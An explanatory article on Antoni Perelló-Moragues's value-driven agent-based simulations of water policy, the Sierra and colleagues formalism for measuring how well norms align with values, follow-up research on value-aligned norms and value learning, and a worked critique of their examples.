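# Antoni Perelló-Moragues's work on value alignment and value-driven policy simulation

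## The researcher and the ideas his work starts from

Antoni Perelló-Moragues is a computer scientist who builds simulations of public policy, mostly water policy, in which human values play an explicit part. A value here is a standard of what is desirable, such as equality or security, that people use to judge situations and actions. He set out his approach in his doctoral thesis, *A value-based approach to agent-based simulation for policy assessment* (2020). He also co-wrote a paper on value alignment, the question of whether a system's goals and behaviour fit human values. His first name appears in print as Antoni, Antonio and Toni, and his surname with and without the hyphen.

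### Career and publications

Perelló-Moragues did his doctorate jointly with the water company Aqualia, the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (IIIA-CSIC) in Barcelona, and the Autonomous University of Barcelona. The Catalan government supported it through its industrial doctorates programme. Pablo Noriega of IIIA-CSIC advised the thesis, and Perelló-Moragues thanks Manel Poch, of the University of Girona, as "virtually a co-adviser". One of the thesis's two case studies is about how cities run their water supply, a subject of obvious interest to Aqualia. In the acknowledgements, he thanks the company's staff for the freedom they gave him.

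The thesis lists eight papers and conference talks. He is first author of six, which deal with policy simulation and the spread of irrigation technology among farmers. One of these, *A Playground for the Value Alignment Problem* (2019), written with Noriega, proposes simulated policy-making as a test case for AI alignment. He is second of four authors on a paper about reasoning with values, and fifth of five on Sierra, Osman and colleagues' *Value alignment* (2021), which formally defines how well a rule fits a value. The group first presented that work at a workshop in 2019. In the thesis he describes these two collaborations as formalisms based on his own framework, so he shares credit for the ideas, but the alignment formulas are joint work with Carles Sierra as lead author.

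By 2021 he was at the University of Girona's Institute of the Environment, his last documented affiliation. It appears on *Modelling domestic water use in metropolitan areas using socio-cognitive agents* (2021), which presents a household model using Barcelona data. He is first author, with Poch, Noriega and two others. In 2022 he was third of seven authors on a study, led by Pol Vidal Lamolla, of water tariffs that vary with the time of day. This is the last entry with his name in *GOAL 06*, IIIA-CSIC's list of publications on clean water and sanitation. He is not an author of a chapter on tourism that Noriega and Poch have in press with a third author. The list covers a single topic, so he may have published elsewhere since.

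### The values that policies leave unstated

Perelló-Moragues starts from the claim that every public policy rests on value choices, and that policy-makers often leave those choices unstated or fail to notice them. He takes from the economist Herbert Simon the point that a policy decision contains both a factual question (what will happen if we do this?) and an ethical one (should it happen?). Values bear on the ethical question and, less obviously, shape the answer to the factual one, because someone has to decide which parts of the world to look at.

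His example is excessive water use, which a government can treat as a matter of households that have not yet bought efficient technology. It will then study households and markets, leaving out the industries that profit from the same water and the option of taxing them. Effects that the analyst leaves out of the model still occur. He reports that managers of public services often deny that their decisions involve values, because they see good management as technical and apolitical. He replies that choosing a criterion of success, such as efficiency rather than equity, is already a choice of value.

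He opens the thesis with two stories. Twentieth-century Spanish governments expanded irrigation to create jobs and keep people in the countryside. More recently, the state has subsidised farming communities that switch together to modern pressurised networks with sprinklers or drip pipes. Some communities accepted, but others refused outright, appealing to tradition, self-management or even aesthetics. Such a subsidy rests on the assumption that farmers care most about productivity, and these farmers evidently cared about other things too.

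The other story is about the bounty on snakes in British India. As he tells it, the colonial government paid for every dead snake, so people bred snakes at home for the money. When the payments stopped, the breeders released them, which left more snakes than before. He gives no source, and the breeding is poorly documented. The Week's *Cobra skin and rat tails* (2019), a newspaper-style column on unintended consequences, already called the evidence thin. Friends of Snakes Society, an Indian snake-rescue group, checked the story much more fully in *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson*, using newspapers and government files.

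In 1872 the Madras Presidency began to pay two annas for each venomous snake. Hunters killed 74 that March and 425,057 in March 1873, and the government paid £15,728 for the year. In May 1873 it halved the reward and restricted it to cobras. That September a newspaper reported an allegation that some people bred cobras for the money, but doubted it because the uncultivated land seemed to hold an unlimited supply of snakes. Officials in Bombay argued in 1877 that higher rewards would encourage breeding, but cited no case of it. Ten years later the Bombay Natural History Society told the government that breeding in confinement was "highly improbable", though people did keep eggs they had found until they hatched, so they could claim the reward for the young. Friends of Snakes Society, which campaigns against the story that people bred cobras for the bounty, found no record from the time of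 a breeding operation and no prosecution. The group is not neutral, but it quotes its documents at length, and they give the story very little support.

The thesis would be little weaker without the snake story. Even if the story is true, it is about a government that misjudged how people respond to money, which is a mistake about facts more than a clash of values. The Spanish farmers are the better example of what Perelló-Moragues has in mind.

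### Values, norms and simulated societies

Psychologists have no agreed classification of values. Perelló-Moragues relies mainly on Shalom Schwartz, whose theory he considers the best supported by evidence. Schwartz and Wolfgang Bilsky define values as beliefs about desirable goals that motivate action. These beliefs hold across situations, so somebody who cares about honesty at work also cares about it at home. People use them to choose and judge actions, policies, events and other people. Each person also ranks their values, and the ranking guides their actions. Schwartz sorts values into ten types by the goal they serve.

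| Type | What a person who holds it seeks |
|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge |
| Hedonism | Pleasure |
| Achievement | Personal success by social standards |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources |
| Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self |
| Conformity | Restraint from acts that upset others or break social expectations |
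| Tradition | Respect for the customs of a culture or religion |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people with whom one is in frequent contact |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature |

Schwartz arranges the ten value types in a circle. People who hold one type strongly tend to hold its neighbours as well, while types on opposite sides, such as power and universalism, tend to conflict.

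Perelló-Moragues distinguishes these individual motives from what he calls social values, such as equity, privacy or public health, which concern a society as a whole. No theory of social values has as much support, and one inventory he cites lists 72 items. He needs both kinds because motives drive the people in his simulations, and he uses social values to evaluate the outcome.

A norm is a rule that governs behaviour. Sierra and colleagues treat norms as a society's means of encouraging some behaviours and discouraging others, and they assume that a norm works by changing the consequences of an action. For example, a higher water fee for heavy users is a norm in this sense because it makes a long shower cost more, even though it doesn't forbid anything.

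Perelló-Moragues uses agent-based simulation to explore what such a rule would do. The simulation is a computer model in which many individual decision-makers, called agents, act and interact. The modeller first selects the details that matter for the question. A citizen becomes a water user with an income, some environmental values and a few possible actions, such as using water or adopting a saving habit. The program then creates a population of these agents and an environment with specific starting conditions, such as the price of water and the level of the reservoirs.

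At each time step, every agent receives the part of that state visible to it, evaluates it against its own standards and selects an action. The program applies the actions, computes the new state, records the figures of interest and starts the next step. Over many steps, patterns can appear that nobody wrote into the program, such as a habit spreading through a district because neighbours copy one another. The modeller then repeats the run with a different policy, and with no policy, and compares the results. Perelló-Moragues expects a simulation to give a clearer view of how a system behaves under different conditions, and occasionally a surprise that deserves investigation. He does not offer the results as forecasts. He thinks actual prediction in policy domains is practically impossible, and he takes seriously the complaint that modellers fit their assumptions to past data.

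Perelló-Moragues's work connects to AI through the value-alignment problem, which is how to make autonomous systems behave in accordance with human values. Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, argued that the danger comes from machines' competence rather than from their becoming conscious. A designer specifies an objective and the machine makes high-quality decisions in pursuit of it. But the objective, in a passage quoted in MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, "may not be perfectly aligned with the values of the human race", which are very difficult to pin down. The interviewer in Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015) summed up Russell's goal for the field as AI that is "provably aligned" with human values. Perelló-Moragues and his co-authors keep the word "provably", but they consider the rules of the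 environment where machines and people interact as well as the objectives inside a machine.

They call that place a socio-cognitive technical system, a regulated shared space in which people and software agents act. An online auction would be an example. Sierra and colleagues assume that the space contains a fixed set of entity types and is always in one definite state, which is the same for everybody. They also assume that this state changes only through permitted events and actions that comply with the rules, so a bid below the minimum has no effect. The system therefore enforces its rules perfectly by construction. This suits an auction site better than a river basin, where a farmer can sink an illegal well. In the simulation, the farmer can do so only if the modeller has included that action.

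### Assumptions about what values are

In both the thesis and the formal paper, values are mental standards that guide choice. They direct a person's attention, are used to judge a situation, and help the person decide what to do about it. Perelló-Moragues acknowledges that people seldom reason explicitly about their values, that they handle routine matters by habit, and that emotion, personality and bias also influence their decisions. The assumption that values guide choice is modest when applied to people, but building it into a software agent is a design decision, because the agent has whatever standards its designer gave it.

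Perelló-Moragues and his co-authors also judge alignment by consequences, so an action is aligned with a value if it improves the measurable features of the world that represent that value. Equity, for example, can be assessed by how many litres of water each person gets a day, without settling what equity means in the abstract. Perelló-Moragues rejects the stronger view that philosophers usually call consequentialism, which is that outcomes alone make an act right. He says some actions may be unacceptable however good their simulated effects. He also acknowledges that somebody must decide how far in time and space to follow the effects.

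Values that concern how a result is achieved remain difficult to model. If one town cuts its water use by a third after a public vote and another does so under threats, a model that tracks only water use will rate the two alike. A modeller who anticipates this problem can add an indicator for consent.

The assumption that different values are commensurable, meaning that they can be compared on one scale, is more contestable. Sierra and colleagues hold that consequentialism eventually commits one to this assumption, though not to any particular formula for combining values. This inference needs more support. If equity and efficiency each have their own indicators, one can rank states of the world by each value separately, but the two rankings don't determine how large a gain in one makes up for a loss in the other.

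Perelló-Moragues's better argument is that people do decide between values. An official torn between safety and privacy will eventually choose, so the two are at least "cognitively commensurable" for that official. He also gives the opposing view of some writers, who call such a choice tragic because the gain in one value cannot cancel the loss in the other.

However, a forced choice does not prove that the person compared the values on a common scale. The official may always put safety first, however much privacy is lost, or follow habit, or toss a coin. Perelló-Moragues himself describes the ways people combine values as unspecified and inconsistent, and notes that the framing of a question changes their answers, which is hard to reconcile with people having a stable scale.

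Even consistent choices may establish only a ranking, while averaging scores across values also requires a common unit. For example, suppose two invented policies are scored from -1 to 1. Policy A gets 0.8 on safety and -0.4 on privacy, an average of 0.2. Policy B gets 0.1 and 0.2, an average of 0.15, so A wins. If someone who thinks the privacy unit is too small doubles the privacy scores, A's average falls to 0 and B's rises to 0.25, so B wins. A long series of questions about trade-offs might fix the right unit for one consistent person, but a single hard choice cannot, and a society contains many people whose units differ.

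Whether an agent needs a common scale for its values depends on how it combines them. Perelló-Moragues requires only that an agent have some procedure for reaching a decision, which can use decision trees, minimum thresholds or weighted averages. The arithmetic mean, which Sierra and colleagues use as their simple example, requires a common scale, but a household that first makes sure it has enough water and only then considers the price doesn't need one. In the conclusions of his thesis, Perelló-Moragues writes that the whole treatment of value assessment deserves "a thorough revisiting", and he suggests less quantitative methods, such as ranking values in a hierarchy.

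## How to measure whether a norm fits a value

Sierra and colleagues consider a norm aligned with a value if it moves the world towards states that people prefer with respect to that value. To measure this alignment, they describe the world as a set of states, score each change of state, and average the scores over the possible courses of events under the norm.

### Scoring a change in the world

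Their model of the world consists of states, actions, and transitions. A transition links one state to another through an action. For example, receiving a salary takes a person from a state with some money to a state with more.

The model represents values as value-based preferences. Each preference is a number from -1 to 1 that measures how much an agent prefers a new state to the old one with respect to one value. A positive number means the agent prefers the new state, a negative number means it prefers the old one, and 0 means it is indifferent. For example, someone who values equality between men and women would give a positive number to a change from unequal to equal pay. Each agent has its own preferences, so two people who both care about equality can score the same change differently.

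Only some properties of a state are relevant to a given value. Equal salaries and equal parental leave matter for equality between men and women, but whether engineers earn between €40,000 and €50,000 does not. Sierra and colleagues require a preference to depend on how fully the relevant properties hold before and after a change of state. They don't specify how to measure this or how to turn it into a number.

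Most people have several values, and a society has many people, so the model also needs rules for combining preferences. One can combine each person's scores across values first and then combine the results across people, or do it in the opposite order. The order makes no difference with simple averages, but with other rules it can change the result from negative to positive. Suppose that a change scores 0.9 on security and -0.5 on privacy for one person, and the reverse for another, and that the rules are to take the worst score across values and the average across people. Combining across values first gives each person -0.5, for an overall score of -0.5. Combining across people first gives 0.2 on each value, for an overall score of 0.2.

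### From a norm to a degree of alignment

Formally, a norm is a logical formula that sets out when an agent can perform an action and what the action leads to. Applying a norm changes the transitions and can create new states. Without taxes, a person who has an amount of money $m$ and receives a salary $w$ ends up with $m + w$. Under a 20% income tax, the same action leads to $m + 0.8w$.

A path is a sequence of transitions in which each one starts where the last one ended. The degree of alignment of norm $n$ with value $v$, for agent $\alpha$, is the average preference over all the steps of all the paths in the world with the norm:

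$$\text{Algn}^{\alpha}_{n,v} = \frac{\sum_{p}\sum_{d=1}^{\text{length}(p)} \text{Prf}^{\alpha}_{v}(p_I[d],\, p_F[d])}{\sum_{p}\text{length}(p)}$$

Here $p_I[d]$ and $p_F[d]$ are the states before and after step $d$ of path $p$, and $\text{Prf}$ is the value-based preference. The norm is aligned with the value if the result is positive and misaligned if it is negative.

A large world has too many paths to list, so Sierra and colleagues propose drawing $x$ paths at random, each $l$ steps long, adding up the scores and dividing by $x \times l$. To compare two norms, they subtract one degree of alignment from the other and call the difference relative alignment.

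### The prisoner's dilemma example

They try the method on the prisoner's dilemma, a standard game in which two players, α and β, each choose to cooperate or defect. In their version, the players win money, which adds up over repeated rounds. The three norms are no tax, an incremental tax that takes 3 from a win of 6 and 5 from a win of 9, and a tax of one third on all winnings. The table gives α's winnings first.

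| Choices in a round | No tax | Incremental tax | One-third tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 6, 6 | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Only β defects | 0, 9 | 0, 4 | 0, 6 |
| Only α defects | 9, 0 | 4, 0 | 6, 0 |
| Both defect | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |

The value is equality. People understand it differently, so Sierra and colleagues give α four possible readings of it. In the next table, "inequality" is the gap between the players' totals divided by the larger total. A player's "growth" is what they won in the round divided by their new total.

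| Equation | What α prefers, in words | Score for one round |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | More equality | Inequality before − inequality after |
| 8 | More equality, if α's own gain is not lower | (1 − inequality after) × α's growth |
| 9 | More gain for α, if equality is not lower | (α's growth − β's growth) ÷ 2 |
| 10 | More gain for α, whatever happens to equality | α's growth |

Each result comes from 20,000 sampled games of ten rounds. In most of the set-ups, one player always makes the same choice while the other chooses at random. In all of these, the incremental tax was best under the strict reading of equality (Equation 7), and the other two norms tied. Under Equations 8 and 9, the three norms tied, except that the incremental tax was again best when β always defected. When both players chose at random, the three norms tied under every reading. Sierra and colleagues explain that such play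 leads to an egalitarian society, and that none of the norms makes it less equal.

A short game shows how Equation 7 works. In the first round both players cooperate, and in the second only β defects.

| Norm | Totals after round 1 | Totals after round 2 | Final inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 6, 6 | 6, 15 | 9/15 = 0.60 |
| Incremental tax | 3, 3 | 3, 7 | 4/7 = 0.57 |
| One-third tax | 4, 4 | 4, 10 | 6/10 = 0.60 |

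Both totals start at 0, so the formula divides zero by zero. The natural choice is to count this as an inequality of 0. Without a tax, the first round then scores 0 and the second scores 0 − 0.60 = −0.60, for an average of −0.30. The one-third tax gives the same average, and the incremental tax gives about −0.29.

### Checking the example

Sierra and colleagues publish the rankings but not the scores behind them. They do not discuss the following points, which come from working through their formulas.

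Equation 7 reduces to the inequality at the start of the game minus the inequality at the end, divided by the number of rounds. The inequality after each round in between cancels out because it counts against that round and in favour of the next. If the players start equal, no norm can score above zero, so the highest-scoring norm is only the least harmful. The average scores are very close when α always cooperates and β chooses at random, at about -0.056 with the incremental tax and -0.059 with either of the others.

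A one-third proportional tax shrinks both totals by a third and leaves the ratio between them unchanged. Every formula uses only ratios, so if the players start from zero, this tax and no tax should tie under all four readings.

The three norms don't always tie in the published results. Under Equation 10, when α always cooperates, no tax ranks first, then the one-third tax, then the incremental tax. They should tie, because α wins either nothing or a fixed amount in each round (6, 4 or 3, depending on the norm), so its growth is the same under all three. They should also tie when β always defects, but the one-third tax ranks last. A starting balance above zero would produce both rankings, because a larger payment would then be a larger share of the total. But it would also break the tie that Sierra and colleagues report between no tax and the one-third tax when β always cooperates. They don't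 state the starting balance or how close two scores must be to count as a tie.

The tie when both players choose at random also looks wrong under Equation 7, because the incremental tax should win here too. Random play gives the players the same winnings on average, but in a single game one of them usually ends up ahead. After ten rounds, the average inequality is about 0.28 with no tax or the one-third tax, and about 0.23 with the incremental tax. That gap is far too wide to be sampling error with 20,000 games, and it is wider than the gap between 0.59 and 0.56 when α always cooperates, where the paper ranks the norms.

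Equation 9 doesn't match its description. A move from totals of 6 and 6 to totals of 15 and 6 makes the players much less equal, so α should not prefer it. But the formula gives the move a score of +0.3, because it measures how far α pulls ahead of β. Equation 8 has a similar fault and gives the same move a score of +0.24.

Better formulas would fix these faults in the example. The assumption that all transitions are equally likely is more serious because it is part of the definition of alignment. In this model, a norm changes what the players receive but not what they do. Yet Sierra and colleagues start from the view that norms influence behaviour through incentives. Even if a fine deterred everybody from an offence, the calculation would include the offence as often as before.

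The incremental tax cuts the reward for joint cooperation to 3, the same as for joint defection, so the players no longer gain anything by both cooperating. Under all three norms, a player also earns more in any single round by defecting, whatever the other does. Two players who cared only about money and reasoned one round at a time would therefore always defect and finish with equal amounts, and the three norms would tie.

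### What the authors left open

Sierra and colleagues assume for simplicity that all transitions are equally likely, and acknowledge that in reality they are not. They suggest giving less weight to improbable paths, or more weight to important states or to the distant future. One might also prefer a steady improvement to a fluctuating one. They leave the rules for combining values and the step from properties to preferences to future work.

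The paper also poses three questions for later research: which set of norms is best aligned with a group's values, which group of agents is best aligned with given norms, and which rule for combining preferences gives the highest alignment. The first is useful to a policy-maker. The other two need restrictions that the paper doesn't supply. With simple averages, the best-aligned group can always be a single person, the one whom the norms suit best. If any combination rule is allowed, the highest alignment comes from a rule that returns 1 regardless of people's preferences.

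### Later work on norms and values

The first extension, from the same institute, replaced random play with strategies. Montes and Sierra (2020), in *Value-Alignment Equilibrium in Multiagent Systems*, define an alignment equilibrium as a set of strategies in which no player can improve their own alignment by changing only their own strategy. This adapts the Nash equilibrium from game theory by replacing winnings with alignment. They use the same game without taxes, start both players at zero, and sample 10,000 games of ten rounds.

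Their score for equality depends only on the state after each round, so the totals partway through the game now count. It runs from 1, when the totals are equal, to -1, when one player has everything. In the two-round game above, without a tax, the average score is about 0.57. If β defects in the first round and both cooperate in the second, the final totals are the same but the average falls to -0.43. A proportional tax would still make no difference.

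Montes and Sierra first let each player cooperate with a fixed probability. When both players valued equality, every pair of equal probabilities was an equilibrium, so two constant defectors were as well aligned as two constant cooperators. When both valued personal gain, the only equilibrium was constant defection, although both would have scored higher by cooperating. Constant defection was also the only equilibrium when one valued gain and the other equality, because the player who valued equality did best by copying the other. The players respond to each other but not to any tax or fine, since Montes and Sierra left norms to future work.

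That future work looked for the best set of norms. *Value-aligned AI*, by Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, reports that Montes and Sierra went on in 2021 to optimise the parameters of norms for the highest alignment.

A separate group, including three researchers from the same institute, developed a method that scores actions instead of states. *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* (Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2023) observes that researchers often use functions for how far a norm promotes a value without defining them mathematically, and cites the 2019 version of the alignment paper as an exception. In its method, each action has two scores for each value, one for doing it and one for not doing it, both from -1 to 1. An obligation promotes the value by half the difference between the two scores, a prohibition by the same amount with the opposite sign,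 and a permission by a chosen fraction of the obligation's amount. The method weights these amounts by the importance of each value, adds them up, and searches for the set of norms without conflicts or redundancies that has the highest total.

This method doesn't require listing paths or assigning them probabilities, but it also doesn't estimate what a norm would cause. Serramia and colleagues illustrate it with the European Values Study, a large survey, using answers from 2017 about divorce and adoption by homosexual couples. The method recommends permitting both in Sweden and the Czech Republic, and prohibiting both in Albania.

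The two values in this example, religion and permissiveness, have little effect on the result. The weight of religion is the share of respondents who call religion important, and the judgement of an action under religion is those respondents' average answer about that action. The remaining respondents supply the weight and judgement for permissiveness. Adding the two parts gives the average answer of everyone surveyed, so the method recommends what the average respondent already favours. Serramia and colleagues present the study only as an illustration, and they list as limitations that the method is utilitarian and assumes a known value system.

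In *Value-aligned AI*, Serramia and colleagues describe another drawback of adding up scores. Several mediocre norms that promote minor values can together outscore one norm that promotes the most important value. They therefore prefer to rank norms without numbers, by the importance of the values the norms promote. The alignment paper's averages are open to a related objection, since gains on minor values can make up for a loss on a major one.

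Osman, who also co-wrote the alignment paper, and d'Inverno address the missing step from a value to measurable properties in *A Computational Framework for Human Values* (2024). They represent a value as a branching diagram with the general idea at the top, more specific versions below it, and properties a computer can check at the bottom. Each item has an importance, which can change with the context.

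Osman and d'Inverno use the example of uHelp, an app for finding help with everyday tasks. For a community of single mothers, fairness meant that people should not ask for much more help than they offer. Volunteers who supported older people rejected this definition because older people mostly ask for help. The volunteers took fairness to mean dividing the work evenly among themselves. Osman and d'Inverno also allow properties of actions themselves, such as a rule that lying is never acceptable, so their model is not limited to outcomes.

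They compute alignment by multiplying each property's importance by how far the behaviour satisfies it, then averaging the results. For two properties with importances of 1 and 0.5 and satisfaction of 0.5 and 0.9, the alignment is 0.475. They call this a weighted average, but they divide by the number of properties instead of the sum of the weights. Perfect behaviour would therefore score only 0.75 in this example, and scores from communities with different weights are hard to compare. The printed formula for balanced give and take is also reversed, requiring a member to make more requests than offers.

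### Learning values from choices

In all this work, somebody has to supply the preferences or the weights. A group around Andrés Holgado-Sánchez at Rey Juan Carlos University in Madrid tries to learn them from people's choices. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) uses data from 388 Swiss train travellers who each chose nine times between two routes. As an alternative to averaging a whole society into one set of preferences, the program sorted the travellers into groups and estimated how much weight each group gave to time, cost and comfort.

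A single set of weights accounted for 80.7% of the choices, and splitting the travellers into three groups raised this modestly, to 84.5%. A group of about 262 travellers cared mostly about comfort, one of 88 about time, and one of 38 about cost. The comfort result needs caution. The researchers defined comfort as fewer changes and more frequent trains, but in the 28% of comparisons where those two features pointed in different directions, they left the program to set which route counted as more comfortable. The single-group version put all the weight on comfort, and they suspect this happened because the program could set those comparisons to fit the choices. Some of what was measured as comfort may therefore be something else.

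Two papers from 2026 extend the approach to sequences of decisions, which brings them closer to replacing the assumption of equal likelihood. *Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) assigns transitions their own probabilities and models agents as choosing the actions that best serve their weighted values. It includes norms only indirectly, for instance through the chance that a rule-breaker is caught and punished.

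In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) also sort agents into groups. They tested their method on 15 simulated firefighters and 28 simulated car drivers whose values they had set beforehand. The learned groups matched 96.8% of the firefighters' preferences and 90.8% of the drivers', compared with 92.2% and 89.0% for the best competing method.

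All three papers assume that people largely agree on what each value means and differ only in how much weight they give it. That assumption fails for equality in the prisoner's dilemma, which has four readings, and for fairness in uHelp, which has two meanings. None of the papers compares norms. To compare two taxes with these tools, a researcher would still have to model how each tax changes the transitions and then let the agents choose again under each tax.

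## Policy simulators built around values, and their use as a test case for AI alignment

Perelló-Moragues's value-driven policy simulators are agent-based simulations in which values define both the goals of a policy and the motives of the people it affects. The simulated agents can respond to a new rule, unlike the players in the prisoner's dilemma example, where a tax changes what they receive but not what they do.

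### The parts of a simulated policy

A policy model has four parts, written $M = \langle D, \pi, V, A \rangle$:

- The policy domain $D$ is the part of the world that the policy should improve. For city water, it includes the households, the tariffs and the way a bill depends on use.
- The policy-schema $\pi$ is the policy itself, with its ends and its means.
- The value model $V$ states which values each party holds, and how that party measures and combines them.
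- The stakeholders $A$ are the people and organisations that act in the domain. At least some are "policy-targets", whose behaviour the policy-maker wants to change.

The policy-schema requires an indicator for every end and an instrument for every means. If the end is a secure water supply, the indicator could be the number of days of supply left in the reservoirs, the means could be managing demand, and the instrument could be a higher price for heavy users. Perelló-Moragues wants policy-makers to consider all four. A government that forgets the end may pursue an indicator such as gross domestic product for its own sake, although it was only a proxy for people's well-being. A government that has ends but no indicators cannot check whether it is achieving them.

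Instruments can work in three ways. Some add something to the domain, such as a water-saving device that households can now buy. Others change rules or prices, such as by discounting the device. The rest act on the stakeholders by giving them information or new powers.

### From a value to a score

A computer can't work with a word like "sustainability", so the modeller has to translate it. The thesis does this in steps, which the table shows for one value.

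| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Abstract value | Sustainability, or benefit to society in the future |
| Meaning in the water domain | Environmental protection, or healthy ecosystems |
| Indicator | Average household water use, in litres per person per day |
| Value function | A score of 1 at 100 litres or less, and 0 at 300 litres or more |
| Value aggregation | For instance, a weighted average with the scores for other values |

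If the value function is a straight line between its two ends, a city that uses 180 litres scores (300 − 180) ÷ 200 = 0.6 on environmental protection. If the city also scores 0.9 on affordable bills, and the policy-maker gives environmental protection twice the weight, its overall score is (2 × 0.6 + 0.9) ÷ 3 = 0.7. If the policy-maker instead required at least 0.65 on every value, the city would fail because its environmental protection score is too low.

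Perelló-Moragues suggests finding indicators by going back and forth between values and instruments. The modeller lists indicators for each value, looks for instruments that affect them, and notes any further indicators that those instruments involve. The search ends when nothing new turns up. He admits that people can question any choice of indicators, since they understand the same value differently.

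In his own examples, the result depends heavily on which indicator is chosen. The thesis also proposes measuring social justice by the share of households that use less than 90 litres of water per person per day, because very low use can be a sign of hardship. A household that uses 80 litres per person therefore gets the top score for environmental protection but also counts as a possible case of deprivation. The indicator in the table, average use across the city, doesn't show whether a household uses little water out of care or out of fear of the bill.

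### Effective policies and good policies

A policy is effective if it achieves its declared goals, and good if it improves the world according to somebody's values. A subsidy meant to get farmers to adopt a technology is effective if they adopt it, whatever else happens. A limit on water pollution can be effective and still look bad to a business that has to pay for treatment. Stakeholders have different values, so they can disagree about whether the same policy is good.

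Perelló-Moragues adds a third standard, acceptability. A policy is acceptable if stakeholders find the outcome close enough to the best alternative they know of that they are unlikely to try to change it. The thesis doesn't give a general formula for combining stakeholders' judgements. He also says that science cannot settle which value judgements are correct, and leaves that question to politics.

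Effectiveness is the easiest of the three to compute, but it is the weakest test because the policy-maker chooses the goals and indicators. If the goal is modest enough, almost any policy counts as effective.

### A city that argues about its water

His most ambitious model simulates politics as well as households. It contains 100 households and six political actors, which he calls policy-influencers, and covers ten simulated years in monthly steps. Household sizes and incomes come from statistics for a district of Barcelona. The next table gives each influencer's values and their weights.

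| Influencer | Values and weights |
|---|---|
| Municipality | Water security 4, competence 2, control 2, citizen involvement 1 |
| Water utility | Competence 3, efficiency 2 |
| Social movement | Citizen involvement 3, social justice 2, control 1 |
| Party NL | Competence only |
| Party SL | Competence 3, social justice 2 |
| Party S | Control 3, social justice 2 |

"Competence" is the share of the service's costs that water bills cover, and "control" is the public share in the utility. Average water use stands for both efficiency and water security. Citizen involvement depends on how many households support a political demand.

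Each household has one of three value profiles. Self-centred households want a cheap service without restrictions, and their only social value is competence. Conservative households value competence, efficiency and water security. Universalist households value control, social justice and citizen involvement.

Dissatisfaction turns into policy through a fixed series of steps:

1. Each household rates its service on two things, the water it received compared with what it wanted, and the bill compared with its income. The program multiplies the two scores and takes the square root, so a good score on one cannot fully make up for a bad score on the other.
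2. The household takes its view of the city's affairs from the influencers. It gives more weight to those that share its values.
3. An influencer whose own scores are low enough raises a demand, and advertises it with certain values. For example, the utility presents higher tariffs as a matter of competence, efficiency and water security.
4. A household whose satisfaction is below 0.6 looks for a demand to support. It must hold at least half of the values in the advertisement. Self-centred households go by their satisfaction with the service, universalists by their political satisfaction, and conservatives by a combination of the two.
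5. The municipality enacts a demand that has enough support. The threshold is 20% of households for a ban on cutting off supply, 30% for social aid and 40% for a change in tariffs. The municipality can also take some measures without support, including a cap on water use.

Perelló-Moragues ran the model first without the influencers and then with them. In the table, water use is in litres per person per day, and cost recovery is the share of costs that bills cover.

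| Households | Influencers | Water use | Cost recovery | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All self-centred | No | 290 | 115% | Satisfaction with the service about 70% |
| All universalist | No | 145 | 95% | Satisfaction with the service about 90% |
| All self-centred | Yes | 290, then 120, later 165 | 115%, then 95%, then 85% | The municipality caps use, then lifts the cap |
| All universalist | Yes | 140 | 90%, then 0%, then about 35% | Households refuse to pay until tariffs fall |
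| Half universalist, a quarter each of the others, in an economic crisis | Yes | 320, then 140 | Moves between 90% and 75% | Over half receive social aid, and about 10% lose their supply |

Conservative households behaved much like self-centred ones, with a few differences. Party NL's demand for a larger private share in the utility failed in most runs, and water use did not rebound after the cap ended. During the cap, the utility's call for higher tariffs won enough support to stop the municipality from lowering them. This happened because conservatives hold all three of the advertisement's values, while self-centred households hold only one and so cannot support it.

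The cap shows how an effective policy can be unacceptable. It cut use to 120 litres at once, but households that wanted 290 litres got only 41% of that. The model gives any supply below 75% of what a household wants a score of at most 0.2. Even if the bill scored perfectly, satisfaction with the service could not exceed about 0.45, so every self-centred household was ready to support a demand. In some runs, party NL used the discontent to win a larger private share in the utility.

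In the universalist city, the social movement objected to the burden of bills on poor households and called a payment strike, which everyone joined. The municipality raised tariffs to make up for the lost income, but the movement and party S then forced them down. Household support for the movement also rose and fell in a cycle. When households backed one of its demands, the movement's score for citizen involvement rose, and it passed its satisfaction on to them. The contented households stopped supporting demands, so the score fell and the discontent returned.

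### What the city model can support

Perelló-Moragues calls the outcomes realistic, but also says he did not validate the model with real data and that the runs are "purely hypothetical experiments". He set many of the thresholds only for testing. Several results follow almost directly from the rules.

Universalist households look for ways to save whenever they use more than 150 litres per person per day, so an average of 145 litres is close to the threshold the modeller set. In the crisis scenario, the payment strike needed more than 50% support and failed with exactly 50%. Only universalists hold the values that the strike appeals to, and they made up exactly half the population, so the strike could not have succeeded in that city. One more universalist household would have made success possible.

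The treatment of social justice has a more serious fault. When the utility is not allowed to cut off supply, the social movement and party S judge social justice by the share of income that poor households spend on water. When cut-offs are legal, they count the households without water instead. As a result, legalising cut-offs can make both more satisfied, provided that few households lose their supply. Perelló-Moragues reports this effect and attributes it to how he modelled their values. In the universalist city, allowing cut-offs together with social aid usually prevented the payment strike, partly because the aid helped poor households out of debt and partly because the indicator changed.

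A larger share of private ownership doesn't change costs or tariffs in the model either. It only makes party NL judge the same cost recovery more favourably. The model also leaves out the company's profits, a notable gap in research done jointly with a water company. Perelló-Moragues acknowledges this gap and calls the company's finances "extremely relevant for the political world".

The model is more useful for exposing conflicts between values. When households save water, they pay less per litre under a tariff that rises with use, and cost recovery falls. Raising tariffs to close the gap hurts poor households. The conflict may be sharper in a real city, because the model assumes that costs fall in proportion to the water supplied, while real pipes cost money however little water they carry. The thesis also points out that social aid can improve cost recovery, because a household that pays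 a little contributes more than one that pays nothing.

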